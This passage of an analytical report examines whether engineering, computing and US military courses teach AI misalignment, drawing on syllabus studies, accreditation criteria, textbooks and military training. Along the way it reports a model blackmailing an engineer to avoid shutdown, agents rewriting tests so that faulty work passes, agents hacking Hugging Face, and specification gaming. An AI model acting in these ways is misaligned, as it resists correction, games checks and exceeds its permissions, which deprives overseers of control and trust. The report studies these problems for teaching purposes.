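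The review puts "value misalignment" in a separate category of concerns specific to generative AI, along with misinformation and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the system reads. Eight courses covered something in this category. Even if every course in both categories taught misalignment, the total would be at most 20 of the 75, and the true number could be one or two. "Value misalignment" might also mean only that a chatbot's answers offend people. The categories don't separate more serious misalignment from everything else, though Mittal and colleagues certainly knew about it. Their background section mentions a safety test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

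A study's abstract can be even less informative than its categories. The Indian paper's abstract names fairness, privacy, transparency and societal impact as recurring topics. It does not mention safety and robustness (16%), which in the full results is twice as common as social impact and justice (8%) and nearly as common as bias and fairness (18%). The abstract of Aljedaani and Parthasarathy's US review, which shares an author with the Indian paper, lists almost the same four themes, so it is weak evidence that American courses left safety out.

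#### When misalignment counts as science fiction

A different problem arises in Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, a study for the American Society for Engineering Education. Hooper collected 24 syllabi for university AI ethics courses from 2023 to 2025 and sorted 285 coded topics into four categories:

- "Timeless Foundations", such as ethical theories (56 codes)
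- "Practical Guidance", such as fairness principles and design checklists (93 codes)
- "Here and Now", such as algorithmic bias and predictive policing (127 codes)
- "Beyond the Horizon", for hypothetical scenarios (9 codes)

Only the last has an obvious place for loss of control. Its signal words include "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

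The 3% figure does not measure how much of the material concerned misalignment. A class on the agents that hacked Hugging Face would not be hypothetical, so a coder who followed the definitions would probably file it under "Here and Now", where nobody could tell it apart from the other 126 codes. A class on the singularity would go under "Beyond the Horizon" even if it never mentioned why a system might learn the wrong goal. The count is also too small to support a strong conclusion, because one researcher did the coding and a second checked it, with agreement of at least 70%.

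Hooper did, however, have a code for another neglected topic, environmental harm, with a definition, a list of signal words, and examples of what should and should not count. Hooper applied the code across all four categories and found only nine instances, eight of them in "Here and Now". This is reasonable evidence that these syllabi rarely mentioned the environment, because Hooper would probably have noticed if there had been more mentions.

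Researchers could treat misalignment in the same way, using signal words such as "reward hacking", "goal misgeneralization" and "scheming". They would count a class on why a correctly rewarded system can still learn the wrong goal, but not one on stickers that make a car misread a road sign. The study would need more than 24 syllabi, because even if the 24 were chosen at random and none covered misalignment, the true share of courses covering it could be as high as about 14%.

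#### When rare topics disappear

Garrett and colleagues drew their categories from the syllabi of 31 courses devoted to AI ethics at 22 US universities, rather than choosing them in advance, but this method can still miss rare topics. They kept only the eight categories that appeared in at least five syllabi. Four of the 31 courses (13%) could therefore have taught a unit on alignment that didn't appear in the results. The researchers put superintelligence under "future of AI", which 26% of courses covered, and the existential threat from AI under a separate category, "philosophy/morality", which 45% covered.

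In *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022) analysed 166 syllabi from around the world using topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together and people then name each group. Five of the ten groups were about course administration, with words like "grade" and "plagiarism". The researchers named the other five media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications.

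None of these is about safety, but the method would probably miss safety even if the courses covered it. Even ethics did not emerge as a separate topic, although the syllabi were chosen because they concerned AI ethics. The philosophy group included the words "machine", "future" and "robot". Javed and colleagues thought this might reflect worries about machines superior to humans, but it might equally reflect attempts to program ethics into machines, or debates about robots in eldercare and war.

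Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept much rarer topics in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis*, a study of courses that teach students to write software with AI. Some of their topic labels applied to only two of 18 courses, but no label covered misaligned agents. One would probably have emerged if several courses had scheduled a class on the subject, so its absence is slight evidence that few did, although such a class could also have been labelled "AI ethics and responsibility".

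#### When researchers were looking for something else

Some studies measure qualities that have little to do with misalignment. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) scored 24 US syllabi on 20 criteria concerning inclusive teaching and fairness. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to score the syllabi from the perspective of four roles, such as an instructor and a head of department. Researchers might use a model in the same way to search thousands of syllabi for misalignment, but they may need to check the results. When the team used GPT-4o mini for simple counts, its totals exceeded the number of syllabi they had given it, and they had to check the numbers by hand. Newer models would presumably do better.

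A keyword search for "misalignment" would also find papers that use the word in another sense. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) uses it for a mismatch within the curriculum between technical depth and social criticism. The paper is a work in progress based on six courses, all of which covered societal harms such as bias, privacy risks, misinformation and job losses.

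They found that courses with more technical depth often explained harms more clearly, while courses with stronger social criticism often discussed harms at length without fully explaining the mechanisms behind them. If the same applies to misalignment, a policy course might name it without explaining how it comes about.

The following table summarizes the category test.

| Study | Courses | Nearest category to misalignment | Would a class on misalignment show up? |
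|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | 75 with AI ethics content | "AI safety and robustness" (12 courses) and generative AI concerns (8) | Yes, but mixed with security and reliability |
| Hooper | 24 | "Beyond the Horizon" (9 of 285 codes) | Only if it sounded futuristic |
| Geng and colleagues | 18 with public topics | "AI ethics and responsibility" (6 courses) | Possibly, if several courses had one |
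| Garrett and colleagues | 31 on AI ethics | "Future of AI" (26%) and "philosophy/morality" (45%) | Not as a separate topic if fewer than five courses had one |
| Javed and colleagues | 166 | Philosophy | Probably not |
| Andrews and colleagues | 24 | None; the criteria concern fairness and inclusion | Probably not |
| Zare and colleagues | 6 | Societal harms in general | Not as a separate topic |

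These results are also less independent than they look. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, analysed 115 technology ethics syllabi from a public list to which instructors had added their own courses. Garrett and colleagues took some of their courses from that collection, Javed and colleagues took 123 of their 166 from a later version of the list, and Zare and colleagues used it to find courses. All four studies probably over-represent instructors who are active on social media and willing to share their materials.

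### Where the usual topics fit

Most of the topics these studies report fall under misuse, attack or output error, though some are not about a source of harm.

| Topic | Usual origin of the harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Output error | The system treats some groups worse than others |
| Privacy | Misuse or attack | Someone mishandles personal data, or an outsider extracts it |
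| Misinformation | Misuse or output error | A person spreads falsehoods, or the system invents them |
| Prompt injection and adversarial inputs | Attack | An outsider tricks the system |
| Transparency | None | It is a safeguard that can help against all four origins |
| Social impact | None | Jobs can disappear even if a system works as everyone intended |
| Value misalignment | Probably misalignment | The system pursues something unintended, unless the term only means offensive answers |

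Of the four most commonly reported topics, bias and privacy concern harms from misuse, attack and output error, while transparency is the most likely to help with misalignment. A student who has learned to examine how a model reached its answer could use that skill to detect a wrong goal, but may not know to look for one.

The attention these courses give to bias also complicates the claim that they present AI as a neutral tool. Garrett and colleagues found that 87% of the 31 AI ethics courses they studied covered bias, more than covered any other topic. A student who learns that an algorithm used in criminal sentencing may be biased has been taught the values criticism, but not the goals criticism. Technical courses may not go even that far, because the researchers suspected that many of them treated bias and fairness as mathematical properties to optimize.

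The second most common topic, automation and robots, appeared in 71% of the AI ethics courses and included self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. A course can cover this topic without covering misalignment, since a system can be autonomous without being misaligned.

### What has changed since 2020

When Garrett and colleagues did their study, loss of control was mainly a topic for speculation. Their examples of teaching about the future of AI included superintelligence, the singularity and a public disagreement between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg over whether AI needed early regulation. Lecturers then had few real systems to discuss, since even the coin experiment had not been done and AI agents were not yet doing office work.

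The categories used to teach AI risk have not kept up with the evidence. The Indian review treats value misalignment as a current problem with generative AI, but Hooper's checklist for teachers reviewing their courses puts superintelligence and existential risk under speculative futures. Its section on present-day problems, "Here and Now", lists bias, surveillance, deepfakes and several other topics, but not systems that pursue unintended goals. A teacher could tick every box in that section without mentioning any of the experiments or incidents of the past two years.

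Students also now use AI agents in their coursework. Geng and colleagues searched in March 2026 for advanced US university courses that require students to use generative AI for graded software engineering tasks, and found 23. In the 14 that used ordinary percentage grading, work requiring AI typically made up 70% of the grade. Of the 18 courses with public topic lists, ten covered agentic development, in which AI agents do much of the programming. The most frequently named tool was Claude Code, an agent that can read and edit program files and run commands.

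These students are therefore working with the kind of system that can misbehave on its own, but few of the published course goals mention deciding whether to trust it. Of the 23 courses, 12 published learning objectives, and two of those listed judging when to trust AI. Two also listed analysing the limitations of AI, while six listed good practice in using AI tools and five listed building software with them. Instructors may discuss trust without making it a formal objective, so the number of courses that cover it may be higher than two.

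Many of the courses teach students to check what an AI system produces. Testing was a topic in ten of the 18, and five of the 12 with published objectives listed evaluating software or other work made with AI as one of them. Such checks are good protection against ordinary programming errors but less reliable against an agent that quietly rewrites the tests. A topic label like "testing" does not show whether a course covers that problem.

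### Engineering outside computing

There is little evidence about what mechanical, civil or systems engineers learn about AI risk. The Indian review drew on engineering institutions but looked only at their computing and AI courses. Hooper divided departments into ten in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 14 in other fields, and did not report engineering separately. Javed and colleagues counted every engineering department as computer science, so their 71 computer science courses may include some from other branches of engineering that readers cannot identify. Their paper does cite earlier studies of ethics teaching in engineering.

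The results for computing probably do not apply to engineering. A civil engineer is more likely to buy an AI system than to train one, and may need to know less about reward functions and more about what to demand from a supplier. A systems engineer, who makes separate components work together, may have to decide which controls an AI agent can operate and what happens when it does something unexpected. Either could encounter AI in a design or management course that a search for "AI ethics" would miss. The Newgiza University guide is partly for engineering teachers, but it is one university's advice and does not show what those teachers tell their students.

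## What do accreditors, model curricula and textbooks ask engineers to learn?

Engineering students have to learn whatever their degree needs for accreditation, even if they skip an elective on AI ethics. ABET, the main US accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, requires some teaching on ethics, safety and the effects of technology on society, but its criteria do not mention misalignment. Neither does the main model curriculum for computer science, although it includes several closely related ideas. The best-known AI textbook does explain misalignment, partly in its technical chapters, so lecturers can use it to teach the subject but don't have to.

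### How a topic becomes compulsory

Accreditation has the most force, because a department that doesn't meet the criteria can lose its accredited status. But ABET specifies abilities and subject areas, and leaves the choice of courses to universities. A model curriculum is much more detailed, listing individual topics and the hours to spend on them, but universities follow it voluntarily. Codes of ethics become part of a degree when an accreditor refers to them. Textbooks have no official standing, but a lecturer who works through a whole textbook will teach whatever is in it.

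### Engineering degrees

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, do not mention AI. Every engineering graduate must be able to design "solutions that meet specified needs with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare". Graduates must also be able to "recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations" and consider how their work affects society, the economy and the environment. A department could meet both requirements with a class on misaligned AI agents, but it could also meet them without covering AI, for example with a class on a bridge collapse.

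ABET adds criteria for each discipline, some of which concern risk. Chemical engineers must study the hazards of the processes they design. Civil engineers must apply principles of risk and resilience, and use a code of ethics to work through dilemmas. The added criteria for mechatronics and robotics include control systems, sensors and embedded controllers, but not safety. Robotics students must still meet the general requirement on public safety, but they have no equivalent of the chemical engineers' clause on hazards, even though they may one day put an AI agent in charge of a machine.

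British rules are more explicit about risk. Under the fourth edition (2020) of the Engineering Council's standard for accredited degrees, graduates should be able to use a risk management process to identify, evaluate and reduce a project's risks. A separate outcome covers security risks. These outcomes apply to all branches of engineering and don't mention AI either.

### Computing degrees and "responsible use"

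ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* require graduates to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". Degree courses must cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society. A computer science degree does not have to cover AI. In October 2024, ABET proposed requiring "substantial coverage" of AI, according to CSAB, the member society that leads on computing degrees. The current criteria do not include that requirement.

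Degrees in AI may soon have their own accreditation criteria. ABET's draft of October 2025 listed "Ethics and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the wording had become "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Graduates would have to be able to evaluate AI systems as well as design and implement them. The final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would apply from fall 2027 if they passed (CSAB, 2026).

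The word "secure" covers attacks. "Ethical and responsible" could include misalignment, but a department could satisfy it by teaching bias and privacy, which most AI ethics courses already cover. The new requirement to evaluate systems might cover more, if lecturers take it to mean testing how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions as well as measuring its accuracy.

Another proposal would affect every accredited computing degree. It would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the first compulsory topic, which is currently "techniques, skills, and tools necessary for computing practice". This closely matches the neutral tool framing. The same list has separate items for security and for effects on society, but the proposal puts AI with the tools and covers only its responsible use. A department could comply by teaching students to protect confidential data and check AI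 output for invented facts.

A reasonable case for the wording is that graduates will use AI in their daily work, and the separate item on social effects would still apply to AI. The wording could also change, since ABET's computing commission approved the proposal only for a year of review and comment, and ABET will take final action in fall 2027 (CSAB, 2026).

A companion proposal would define professional responsibilities as obligations expressed through "established codes of professional ethics and conduct". The best-known code in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Its 2018 version is stricter about machine learning than any of ABET's criteria, calling for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing risks. Under the code, developers who can't reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess it often or not deploy it.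 That advice applies well to misalignment, since developers often can't predict how a learned goal will affect a system's behavior in new situations. But the code doesn't explain how a system might acquire the wrong goal, so students who know it may be careful without knowing what to look for.

### The model curriculum, CS2023

Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, known as CS2023, for ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The guidelines set out what a computer science degree should contain. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) describes three levels of topics. Every graduate must know the "CS Core". The "KA Core" (for "knowledge area") contains topics recommended for deeper study, and everything else is optional.

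ACM's chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the subject 12 hours in the CS Core and another 18 in the KA Core. Three of the 12 hours go to applications and societal impact. Neither alignment nor reward misspecification appears, even as an optional topic, but several related topics do.

| Topic in the AI chapter | Level | How it relates to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, goal-based and utility-based agents | CS Core | Introduces systems that pursue goals |
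| "Underspecified or ill-posed problems" | CS Core | Shows that developers can state a task badly |
| Bias and "unintended consequences" | CS Core | Covers harm that nobody intended |
| Human autonomy and oversight | CS Core | Raises the question of who can intervene |
| Overview of reinforcement learning methods | KA Core | Could show how rewards shape behaviour |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Optional | Infers what people want from what they do |
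| Agent architectures and agent theory | Optional | Analyses how agents choose their actions |
| Human oversight and control of robots | Optional | Applies oversight to machines that act in the world |

The CS Core teaches students that some agents choose whichever action scores highest, and that developers sometimes describe a problem badly. A student who knows both is close to understanding specification gaming. But CS2023 puts these ideas in separate units, and no listed topic covers what a capable agent would do with a badly chosen objective.

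All students learn to test a model on held-out data, meaning examples that developers kept out of training, and this core topic could even give them false confidence about goal misgeneralization. Such a test works well for detecting overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. But the corridor robot that had learned to walk right would have passed it perfectly, because the held-out levels would also have had the coin at the far end. A lecturer could introduce goal misgeneralization in a few minutes as an exception to a rule students already know.

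#### Why alignment is missing

The drafting records suggest that nobody pressed for alignment, not that the committee rejected it. The committee often made the changes reviewers asked for. According to ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* (2023), it added inverse reinforcement learning because a reviewer suggested it. Later, a reviewer complained that the unit on agents ignored ethics, and the committee added ethics to the unit. Another reviewer wanted more emphasis on ethics generally. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records that the committee then raised the time for applications and societal impact from two hours to three at both core levels, partly to make room for generative models.

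ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* (2023) shows that reviewers asked for a separate unit on AI ethics, but the committee chose instead to spread ethics across the other topics and cover the rest under societal impact. In the three reports' comments, no reviewer asks for alignment to be covered. The reports include only the most important comments, so someone may have raised it in a minor one that was left out.

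The last round of comments on CS2023 was in October 2023, well before the blackmail experiments and the incidents of 2026. The committee expected its work to go out of date quickly and told lecturers that it was "imperative" to follow current advances and consider teaching them. A lecturer who adds a class on misalignment is therefore following CS2023, even though it doesn't cover the subject.

### How many degrees require ethics?

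ABET's criteria do not require departments to run an ethics course, and many don't. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), a review of 250 computer science degrees worldwide by James Weichert and colleagues, found that 33% required a separate ethics course and that almost half of the universities did not offer one.

The figure is higher when ethics taught inside technical courses is included. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* cites a count by Barkhuff and Zegura, who found that 55% of 100 American bachelor's programmes required some ethics instruction on this broader definition. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 45% and 65%. The gap between 33% and 55% is not a reliable estimate of how many programmes teach ethics only inside technical courses, because the 33% comes from a worldwide sample.

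A compulsory ethics course may also contain little about AI. In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) point out that students usually have to take only a general computing ethics course, if their university has one. They tried out three lectures on AI ethics and policy in a graduate course that fulfils their department's ethics requirement. For the assignment, groups of students either bypassed a model's restrictions or adjusted a model to follow an ethical principle of their choice.

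Students who do this assignment will probably learn that making a model behave as intended is harder than it sounds. But "alignment" in the assignment means getting a model to respect a principle such as fairness. Students could complete it without learning that a system might acquire a goal nobody chose.

### What the textbooks contain

The strongest counterexample to the claim of omission is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose fourth edition appeared in 2020. The first chapter describes the usual approach to AI, in which a machine optimizes a fixed objective that people give it. Russell and Norvig argue that this approach is inadequate in the long run because people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. They use the term "value alignment problem" for the difficulty of matching a machine's objectives to human ones.

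They return to it in the technical chapters. The chapter on simple decisions shows that a robot that is unsure what its owner wants can have a reason to let the owner switch it off, because the owner's decision is evidence about whether the robot's plan was good. A robot that is certain of its objective has no such reason. The chapter on decisions involving several agents extends the idea to games in which a machine has to work out a person's preferences. A late chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety discusses systems that score well without doing what their designers intended. These passages are a small part of a book of more than 1,000 pages, but a student who reads them will have seen an explanation of how misalignment can arise.

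Other standard textbooks cover less. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) warns briefly in an early chapter that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose. The book leaves the wider dangers of badly designed rewards to its final chapter, which a course may never reach. *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville has no section on misspecified objectives. The closest topic it covers is adversarial examples, a form of attack in which inputs are altered to fool a model.

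All three books came out before the coin experiment. Russell and Norvig, like Sutton and Barto, mainly explain specification gaming, in which a badly chosen objective causes trouble. Their readers may conclude that a correct reward would solve the problem, but the coin experiment showed that it might not.

Textbooks can influence what becomes compulsory. CS2023's reviewers wanted more weight for constraint satisfaction, a technique for solving problems such as timetables and Sudoku. One argued that it had its own chapter in Russell and Norvig. The committee, which included Norvig, moved the topic from optional to KA Core and increased the KA Core hours for search from four to six. Someone could have made a similar argument for AI alignment.

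Mathematical courses could also cover AI risk. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* notes that students of computing theory often learn Rice's theorem. It proves that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A lecturer could apply this to software that supposedly guarantees that any AI system is aligned. The theorem rules out a perfect test for all systems, though it may still be possible to prove things about a particular one. According to the same paper, standard theory textbooks contain no ethics material that would prompt such a discussion.

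### Does hazard analysis already cover the problem?

Engineers outside computing might seem better prepared, because safety engineering has never assumed that harm requires a malicious or careless user. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part could fail, and the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers who study either method learn that a machine can hurt people who are using it properly.

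Both methods mainly look for things that fail to do their job, so they can miss misalignment. Suppose a team analyses a coding agent whose work has to pass a set of tests. They list "agent produces faulty code" as a failure and "tests detect the fault" as the safeguard, and the risk looks small. If the agent rewrites the tests, they still run correctly and pass, so nothing on the list has happened.

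Misalignment can also make redundant checks less reliable than engineers calculate. If two independent checks each miss 1% of faults, together they miss only 0.01%. But an agent that has learned to make its work look right may get faults past both. If every fault that gets past the first check also gets past the second, the pair misses 1%, 100 times as many. Safety engineers already know this pattern as common-cause failure, and they look for shared causes such as a power cut or a flood. They would need to count the agent itself as a possible shared cause.

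A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, fits AI agents better. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed. Engineers list the actions that each controller in a system can take and work out when each one would be dangerous. A team might notice that the coding agent can edit the test files. They could then remove that permission without having to predict why the agent might edit them. But an agent with general access to a computer can take far more actions than anyone could list.

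Engineering education covers developing a specification as well as meeting one. ABET defines engineering design as a way "to meet desired needs and specifications within constraints", and the definition includes developing requirements and considering risks. Software engineering degrees must cover both verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets the real need. Validation is a good defence against specification gaming because it can reveal that the team chose the wrong measure.

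Goal misgeneralization can get past both checks, as it would with the corridor robot if the coin never moved during testing. Engineers are used to products that may fail outside the conditions they tested, as a bridge may under an unusual load, but less used to a product that stays fully capable in new conditions and applies its abilities to a different goal. To guard against this, they would have to identify which features of the tests never varied and vary them before anyone relies on the system.

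## What are military personnel taught about AI risk?

Public descriptions of US military AI courses mostly concern how to use AI. The risks they mention are careless use, wrong answers and enemy action. None of the descriptions mentions a system that pursues an unintended goal, but this is weak evidence of what is taught, because the armed forces rarely publish their lessons. Military policy goes further and calls for people to be able to switch off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. However, it generally treats such behaviour as a fault and does not explain why a system in good working order might behave that way.

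### What Congress asked for

In section 256 of the defence authorization act for 2020, Congress told the US Defense Department to write a strategy for teaching service members about AI. Several of the subjects it listed for the curriculum concerned design and use, such as software coding, military applications, and how machine learning systems reach decisions. Three concerned risk: ethical issues, the potential biases of AI, and potential weaknesses in the technology.

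Bias is a form of output error. A lesson on ethics could cover many topics, though in a military course it would probably deal with the lawful use of force. "Weaknesses" is broad enough to include misalignment, but an instructor could cover weaknesses by showing only how an enemy might fool an image classifier. It is understandable that Congress did not mention goal misgeneralization, since nobody had yet done the coin experiment.

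The department's *AI Education Strategy* followed in 2020 and divided the workforce into six types of learner. "Lead AI" was for senior leaders, "Create AI" for specialists who build systems, and "Employ AI" for people who use them. The other three groups, "Drive AI", "Embed AI" and "Facilitate AI", manage, integrate and support AI projects. The Department of Defense still has the strategy on its web page of training resources.

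This division makes sense for skills, because an infantry officer does not need to know how to train a neural network, but it works less well for risk. If only the people who create systems learn how training can go wrong, the people who watch those systems in the field will not know what to look for. AI agents have also made the groups less distinct, since an officer who has never written a program can now use an agent to build one.

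### Forty-five minutes for every Marine

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to finish the 45-minute basic AI course by 31 December 2026. Later recruits have a year from the end of their entry-level training. Marines only have to take the course once, so they may still be relying on it years later.

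The order mentions "significant risks" from new technology, but the only one it specifies is that an adversary might exploit the technology more effectively. That risk is a reason to use more AI, and a Marine can't learn from it how the Corps' own systems might go wrong. According to the order, Marines should finish the course with "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools". "Risk-informed" suggests that the course covers some risks, but the order does not list them.

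Marines who take the course on their own phones or laptops can do the practical exercise with a commercial chatbot instead of the military platform, so the course should at least warn them not to paste in anything sensitive. A spokesman, Maj. Hector Infante, said the course introduces "responsible use considerations" and includes interviews with experts on policy and operations, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026).

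Misalignment would be most likely to come up in those interviews, but Task & Purpose (2026), a military news site, reported that no details about the questions or the experts' views were immediately available. Neither the order nor the spokesman's statements mention misalignment, though the course could be better than they suggest.

Task & Purpose illustrates the limits of AI with an experiment in which an AI security camera failed to detect Marines who somersaulted or hid under a cardboard box. The cause probably resembles that of goal misgeneralization, since the system had presumably learned to recognize people from examples in which nobody somersaulted. But a system with a misgeneralized goal would have detected the Marines and then skilfully done something nobody wanted. Someone who knows only the somersault story will expect AI to fail through incompetence.

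### Officers who build their own agents

The Army staff college's elective, which uses the rifle comparison, covers AI in much more depth than the Marine course. Its instructors explain how language models work, including how they take in data and what tokens are (the fragments of text a model processes). Students then build agents for their next units. The students included chaplains, medical officers and military police, and Hauck reports that nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. The college expects the number of students who leave with AI skills to nearly triple next year.

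Hauck's article calls the graduates "Soldier developers". Lt. Col. Anthony Joyce, who teaches the elective with Williams, imagines a million soldiers making the Army "the world's largest software developer overnight". If he is right, many soldiers will need to know things that a careful user does not need to. An officer who builds an agent writes its instructions, decides which files it can open, and judges whether it works. The officer can't change what the underlying model learned in training, but a badly chosen measure of success makes specification gaming more likely, and every unnecessary permission gives the agent another way to do harm.

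Some of these agents may act less independently than the name suggests. One student, Lt. Col. Victor Simukonda of the Zambian army, built a system that helps soldiers understand doctrine. An earlier project at the college also produced something closer to a specialized chatbot than to an agent. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes a one-day wargame in which 32 students tested military plans. They entered their moves, and the AI returned about a page and a half on what would happen next. They completed nine turns that day, compared with about two when using dice.

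The students first had two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding its outputs. Each turn took about 20 minutes, so in three hours they had to assess roughly 13 pages of predictions as well as plan their own moves. The main danger here is output error, and the system's builders were alert to it. Capt. Regina Ebell called AI "a partner you need to guide, not a magic box". Capt. Tyree Meadows said leaders must know how to criticize its outputs and when not to use it, but a person can override an output only after noticing something wrong with it.

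A wargame would be a good place to teach specification gaming. In a famous example from the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a program called Eurisko in a tournament for designing fleets of imaginary spaceships, and it won. The organizers changed the next year's rules to reward fleets that could manoeuvre quickly, and Eurisko won again with a plan that included destroying its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The rules allowed this, but no admiral would want it. An instructor could tell the story in two minutes and then ask students what their own agents would sacrifice for a good score.

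The rifle comparison is less helpful for this purpose. A soldier usually knows at once when a rifle jams, because it stops firing, and there is a short drill for clearing it. Suppose developers train a driverless supply truck in exercises and reward it only for reaching its platoon. In every exercise, the platoon waits where the marked trail ends, so the truck may learn to drive to the end of the trail. If it does, and the platoon later moves to a ridge, the truck will still drive skilfully there, to the trail's end, rather than to the platoon. Its engine, sensors and navigation would pass every check, so soldiers looking for a malfunction would find no fault to fix.

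### Three days for future planners

The Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains mid-career officers as planners, ran its first AI module in July 2025. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) describes three lessons totaling ten and a half classroom hours. The subjects ranged from AI theory and "ethical considerations of AI" to using AI tools and leading organizations that depend on them.

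Six students from the previous year designed the module with two faculty members, who adopted the final draft almost unchanged. One of the six, Maj. Justin Webb, said they chose activities that would help officers "become more lethal warfighters with AI", and that students spent several hours using tools such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage. The hours spent on these tools leave limited time for theory and ethics.

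A course designed by students can change quickly, which helps in a subject where last year's examples go out of date. But students can include only the risks they have heard of. If nobody had taught the six designers about misalignment, they could easily have left it out. Yandura does not say in the article whether they included it.

### What comes with the chatbot

Many service members learn about AI mainly by using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The platform had passed a million users by the time the Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

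Sources told DefenseScoop around the launch that the Pentagon had not yet issued comprehensive guides or formal training, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. The Pentagon did promise free training sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI". Its announcement also told users that connecting Gemini to Google Search would make the outputs reliable and greatly reduce hallucinations (invented facts).

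The data ban concerns misuse, and the assurance about hallucinations concerns errors in the output. Building confidence is reasonable for people who are nervous about new software, but some users may already trust it too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested West Point cadets for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

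Local training may cover more. Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma held a GenAI.mil workshop, and two smaller sessions dealt with prompt writing, AI agents and "model behavior", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. The material on model behavior could have covered agents that deceive their operators, or why a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, but the article doesn't indicate which the instructors chose.

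Some users also turn to unofficial tutorials. Marine Corps Times reports that Kyle Moschetto, a former Marine cyber officer who is now a consultant, tells viewers of one video to think of GenAI.mil as "a military-grade version" of familiar AI tools, with government security around it. That security protects data and helps keep outsiders out, but it does not change the goals a model has learned. In Anthropic's experiments, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI resorted to blackmail.

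Those experiments were artificial, and a chatbot that only drafts memos has little opportunity for blackmail. But the department wants AI to do more than draft memos. When it announced Gemini for Government, it said the product "empowers agentic workflows", according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Users who learned to check a chatbot's facts will need different habits once the same platform can carry out tasks for them.

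### Tool or teammate?

US military leaders do not always describe AI as a tool. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told employees that AI "should be your teammate", as SOAA also reports. But in his memo on GenAI.mil, he described something much more like office software, for writing documents, doing research and formatting content. A video on Air University's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents pairing people with machines as more than using a tool. Simukonda, at the staff college, said he had learned to stop seeing AI "as merely tools that we create" and to start with the problem he wanted to solve.

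I doubt that calling an AI system a "teammate" brings officers closer to the idea of misalignment. The word implies that the system has aims, but soldiers expect teammates to share their aims and to admit mistakes, so it mostly encourages trust. It would be useful if an instructor went on to ask what a unit does about a new member whose loyalties nobody has tested.

Some officers describe AI as a tool in order to limit its role. Maj. Gen. John Jarrard, who then led the 4th Marine Division, said that the Marines would not "outsource kill, no-kill decisions to an algorithm". This rule, like the Marine Corps University recommendation that AI should not make the final decision, is about who decides. It doesn't cover whether to believe the information an algorithm supplies for that decision.

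### How the courses rate

The table applies the four origins of harm and the three-level scale to the public descriptions.

| Course or training | Public evidence | Harms mentioned | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps Basic AI Course | Order and spokesman's statements | Misuse, in general terms, and adversaries' use of AI | Absent |
| Staff college elective on agents | Press article | None specified for AI | Absent |
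| Staff college wargame | Press article | Output error | Absent |
| School of Advanced Military Studies module | Press article | "Ethical considerations", unspecified | Absent |
| GenAI.mil at launch | Announcement and news reports | Misuse and output error | Absent |
| Tinker workshop | Press article | None specified; "model behavior" could include some | Unclear |

Military press officers write most of these articles to publicize a success, so they would have little reason to mention a lesson on deceptive agents even if the course included one. The Marine Corps order is better evidence because it is an official document with a course description and a stated aim, which is more experimentation. Even so, one order and a handful of articles cannot support a general claim that the US military does not teach misalignment.

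### AI in the annual security course

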